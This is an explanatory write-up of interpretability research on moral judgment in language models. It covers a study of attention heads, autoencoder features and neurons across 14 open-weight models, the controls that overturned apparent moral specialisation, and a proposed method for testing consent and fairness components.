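Yu and colleagues also steered with the ten sparse autoencoder features closest to each direction, and in 17 of 20 cases this had a larger effect than steering with the direction itself. GPT-5.1 described the features and matched them to foundations, and people checked the results, but some matches are still odd. One "fairness" feature responds to text about the strength of evidence in medical studies, and one "authority" feature responds to job titles containing the word "assistant". A group of features can evidently raise a questionnaire score even if some of them have little to do with the value.

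### Pairs of phrases for five kinds of judgment

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) compares moral judgments with judgments of prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence. It uses pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, with one version better than the other. In a moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. In a prudential pair, someone inspects or forgets the tent before a camping trip, and in an etiquette pair, a guest greets or avoids the host. Descriptive pairs, such as a harvest after steady rain or after drought, involve no judgment of anyone's conduct.

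Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which kind each was meant to be. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four annotators chose the intended better version and at least four identified the intended kind of standard. That left 227 pairs: 80 moral, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 3 for how much a pair concerned morality, and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2.

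The experiment tested the pairs on 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each prompt began with two fixed sentences that call a sunny day good and a flat tire bad, followed by a phrase ending in "is morally" or just "is". The model's score for a phrase is the total probability it gives to 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", minus the total for 14 negative ones. The difference between the scores of the two phrases in a pair measures how strongly the model prefers the better one.

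The main components in the study are attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Using an older set of 73 moral and 32 descriptive pairs, the researchers ran each model on the worse version of each pair but replaced one head's output with that head's output on the better version. The resulting change in score is the head's effect. In each model they picked the ten heads whose effects on moral pairs most exceeded their effects on descriptive pairs. Many researchers would call these the model's moral heads.

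To compare kinds of judgment, Liga and colleagues used shares:

share of a head = |effect of the head| / sum of |effects| over all heads

Suppose the ten heads' effects add up to 0.6 on a moral pair, out of 2.0 for all heads, and to 0.3 on an etiquette pair, out of 1.0. Their effects are twice as large on the moral pair, but their share of the total is 30% on both. The ratio of the shares is 1, so it gives no evidence that these heads respond specifically to moral content.

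### The same heads for every norm

The researchers compared the ten heads' share on moral pairs with their share on pairs about other norms. Averaged over the 14 models, the ratio of the first to the second was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Before running the models on these pairs, the researchers had decided that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 was too close to 1 to count as moral specialisation. When they dropped the two opening sentences and kept "morally", the ratio was 1.12, a slight lean towards moral pairs. Replacing "morally" with "socially" gave 1.08, so most of that lean doesn't depend on a moral word.

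The heads also do more than detect the word "morally". Without it in the prompt, they still had four to five times the share of ten randomly chosen heads. Replacing their output with its average over all prompts then removed 18% of the typical model's preference on moral pairs and 21% on pairs about other norms, compared with 23% and 28% when the prompt included the word.

Even "judgment of conduct" may be too narrow a name. Liga and colleagues wrote 58 more pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, but nobody does anything right or wrong. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about norms. The heads seem to help decide whether something is good or bad, and to contribute somewhat more when the phrase involves a person than when it is about a thing.

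The researchers also used 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments, half of them acceptable ("I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people") and half not. Removing the ten heads took away 37% to 39% of the difference in average score between the two halves, depending on the prompt, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads. This shows that the models need these heads for moral judgments, but not that the heads form a moral circuit, because every scenario in the test is a moral one and the models may need the same heads for other judgments. The models still ranked most scenarios correctly without the heads. With one of the prompts, the chance that an acceptable scenario outscored an unacceptable one fell only from 90% to 86%.

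An assistant usually has to choose an action, which may work differently from completing a sentence with "wrong". The researchers tested this by asking models to choose between the two versions of a pair, presented as options A and B. Removing the ten heads did more damage than removing every random set in only six of the 14 models on moral pairs, and in seven on pairs about other norms. Heads that shape a model's verdict in words may therefore matter less to what it chooses.

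### Features that detected a word

The word "morally" explains much more about the sparse autoencoder features. Liga and colleagues examined 14 autoencoders from seven of the models and selected features that changed more between the two versions of a moral pair than between those of a neutral pair. For one autoencoder, they then swapped the endings of the prompts. The table shows the average activation of its 91 selected features:

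| Phrase | Ending | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Other norm | "morally" | 0.108 |
| Neutral | its original ending, usually "typically" | 0.001 |
| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |
| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |

A neutral phrase that ended in "morally" activated the features far more than a moral phrase that ended in "typically". The new pairs gave the same result in all 14 autoencoders. When both kinds of phrase ended in "morally", neutral phrases, such as one about a harvest, produced 70% to 99% of the activation that moral phrases, such as one about cruelty, did.

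In the autoencoders from deeper layers, "ethically" at the end of the prompt typically produced 79% of the activation that "morally" did, and "socially" produced 50%. The word's position also mattered. Opening the sentence with "Morally speaking" produced only 18%, hardly more than the 16% with no such word.

Some features did respond more strongly to moral content. When the researchers selected features by comparing moral pairs with pairs about other norms, they got smaller sets, which responded much less to descriptive phrases in 11 of the 14 autoencoders. Removing these sets had almost no effect on the models' preferences, with one exception. The autoencoders also reproduced very little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so they could have missed moral features that the models have.

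### What the models keep separate

The same study contains evidence that the models distinguish morality from other standards. The researchers gave each model five example sentences, then asked it to complete a sentence made of a phrase followed by "is a matter of". In 81% to 92% of cases, the models gave the highest probability to the standard the annotators had chosen, compared with 20% for guessing among the five standards.

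This information also has some influence on verdicts. In eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers estimated which direction in the hidden state leads the model towards moral words. Removing that direction, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models, and weakened other preferences less or not at all. So the models don't treat moral matters exactly like matters of taste, although most of the verdict remains without this direction.

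Information about the right standard is widespread across heads, so finding it in a head is a poor reason to label that head moral. A classifier that read only the output of the ten selected heads identified the right standard 83% of the time, but the same kind of classifier did equally well on ten random heads. A researcher who had probed only the selected heads might have taken the 83% as proof that they were moral.

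Liga and colleagues also found a few hundred neurons, single units in the feed-forward layers, that looked moral. In four Llama models, neutralising them weakened verdicts on new moral pairs by 5% to 9% and left other verdicts nearly unchanged. The researchers then wrote 23 matched cases whose two versions differ only in who bears the consequence. One compares driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt with driving off without fastening your own. Neutralising the neurons weakened judgments of both versions about equally, with a difference of one or two percentage points in the two largest Llama models. The neurons therefore seem to respond mostly to the kind of situation, such as a danger on the road, regardless of who is at risk. The hidden states did contain the distinction, since a classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the version with a victim in 90% of the matched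 cases.

Steering showed that the label "moral direction" could refer to two different things. A direction from worse to better conduct, computed only from pairs about non-moral norms, raised moral, non-moral and descriptive evaluations alike in all 14 models, much like the shared compliance signal in the workplace study. A direction from non-moral to moral subject matter made the models more likely to call something a moral matter but lowered evaluations of every kind. Likewise, a developer who found a direction for "consent is at stake here" would not yet have one for "consent was respected".

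This distinction makes the two studies compatible. Yu and colleagues built their directions by subtracting one kind of violation from another, which would emphasize the kind of issue a scene involves. The heads that Liga and colleagues studied help produce the verdict, whatever the issue.

### Controls that changed the conclusions

Liga and colleagues found several early results that pointed to specialised moral components, but these did not hold up when they improved the comparison. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on descriptive ones. But nearly every head had larger effects on the moral pairs, by a factor of 2.25 on average, so the count mostly measured a difference between the two sets of prompts. The factor was only 1.03 when the moral pairs were compared with pairs about other norms that had the same ending and answer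 words. Shares remove this kind of difference by comparing each head with the rest of the model on the same pair.

The count of features was also misleading. Between 4 and 18 times as many features separated moral from neutral pairs as separated moral pairs from other norms, but this does not show that most of the features encode norms in general. The moral and non-moral norms both ended in "is morally", and swapping the endings showed that the features responded to that wording.

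Choosing heads because they did well on moral pairs also creates a bias. These heads will tend to favour moral pairs, partly by chance and partly because any two sets of prompts use the heads slightly differently. Liga and colleagues therefore chose ten heads on half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half, then did the same with the pairs about other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, the heads chosen on moral pairs favoured moral pairs by a factor of 1.04, and those chosen on other norms favoured other norms by 1.01. Removing random sets of heads checks whether the damage is specific to the selected heads. In two small models, removing some random sets of ten heads destroyed the preference completely, so in those models the damage from removing the selected heads is little evidence of what those heads do.

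Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral foundations in a model with about 1 billion parameters. The six directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for directions for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic. Moral content may therefore have a common signal of its own. But moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson did not test emotional sentences about non-moral matters, which could rule out emotion as the explanation. The choice of comparison sentences can also create a common signal. When the non-moral concepts all shared one pool of neutral sentences, instead of each having its own matched set, their average similarity rose to 0.53.

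### Testing a component named "consent" or "fairness"

Nobody has yet tested a consent component this way, but the studies suggest how to do it. The developer of the workplace assistant would start with pairs that differ only in whether the colleague agreed, such as "telling the manager about the illness after the colleague said yes" and the same phrase ending in "no". Comparison pairs would have the same form but differ on another value, such as privacy, where the conversation could take place in a closed office or a crowded lift. If the component accounts for the same share of the effect on both sets, it is probably part of a general evaluator.

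To check that a component labelled "consent" doesn't just detect the word, some prompt pairs should express agreement without using it, and some prompts should contain it where nobody's agreement matters, as in "the consent forms are in the top drawer". A harder test uses two prompts in which someone tells a manager about a colleague's diagnosis. The colleague has agreed to share the diagnosis in the first prompt, but only holiday dates in the second. A component that responds equally to both detects agreement regardless of what was agreed to, and an assistant that relied on it would treat permission to share holiday dates as permission to share the diagnosis.

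To test a fairness component, the developer could hold inequality constant and vary whether it is fair. Paying Ana twice as much as Ben seems fair to most people if Ben worked half as long as Ana, and unfair if he worked just as long. A component that responds the same way to both cases may be detecting unequal numbers rather than unfairness.

Annotators who don't know the purpose of the pairs should confirm which value is at issue in each one. This was fairly easy for Liga and colleagues, because few people confuse cruelty with a non-moral fault such as bad hedge-trimming. Consent and privacy are often at stake together, and a rule like theirs would exclude many pairs that involve both. It would probably exclude the original disclosure case, which involves harm, privacy and consent. A component could therefore fit its label on cases that involve a single value and still behave unpredictably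 on the mixed cases that an assistant has to decide.

Choosing heads on one value and testing them on another would also need a control for topic. If heads chosen on consent pairs favour consent, and heads chosen on privacy pairs favour privacy, the model may have separate components for the two values, or the two sets of pairs may simply differ in topic. The developer could check by choosing the heads on medical cases and testing them on cases about money or photographs, where a component for consent should still favour consent.

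The component should also affect decisions. Removing it should reduce the effect of the colleague's agreement on the assistant's decisions more than removing random components does, and should leave decisions that depend on other values mostly unchanged. The developer would have to measure this on actual choices to disclose or refuse, in full conversations. Liga and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from phrases of a few words, and they gave even the instruction-tuned models plain text to complete, without the chat format an assistant uses. Their largest model has 14 billion parameters, so a larger assistant may distribute functions differently across its components.
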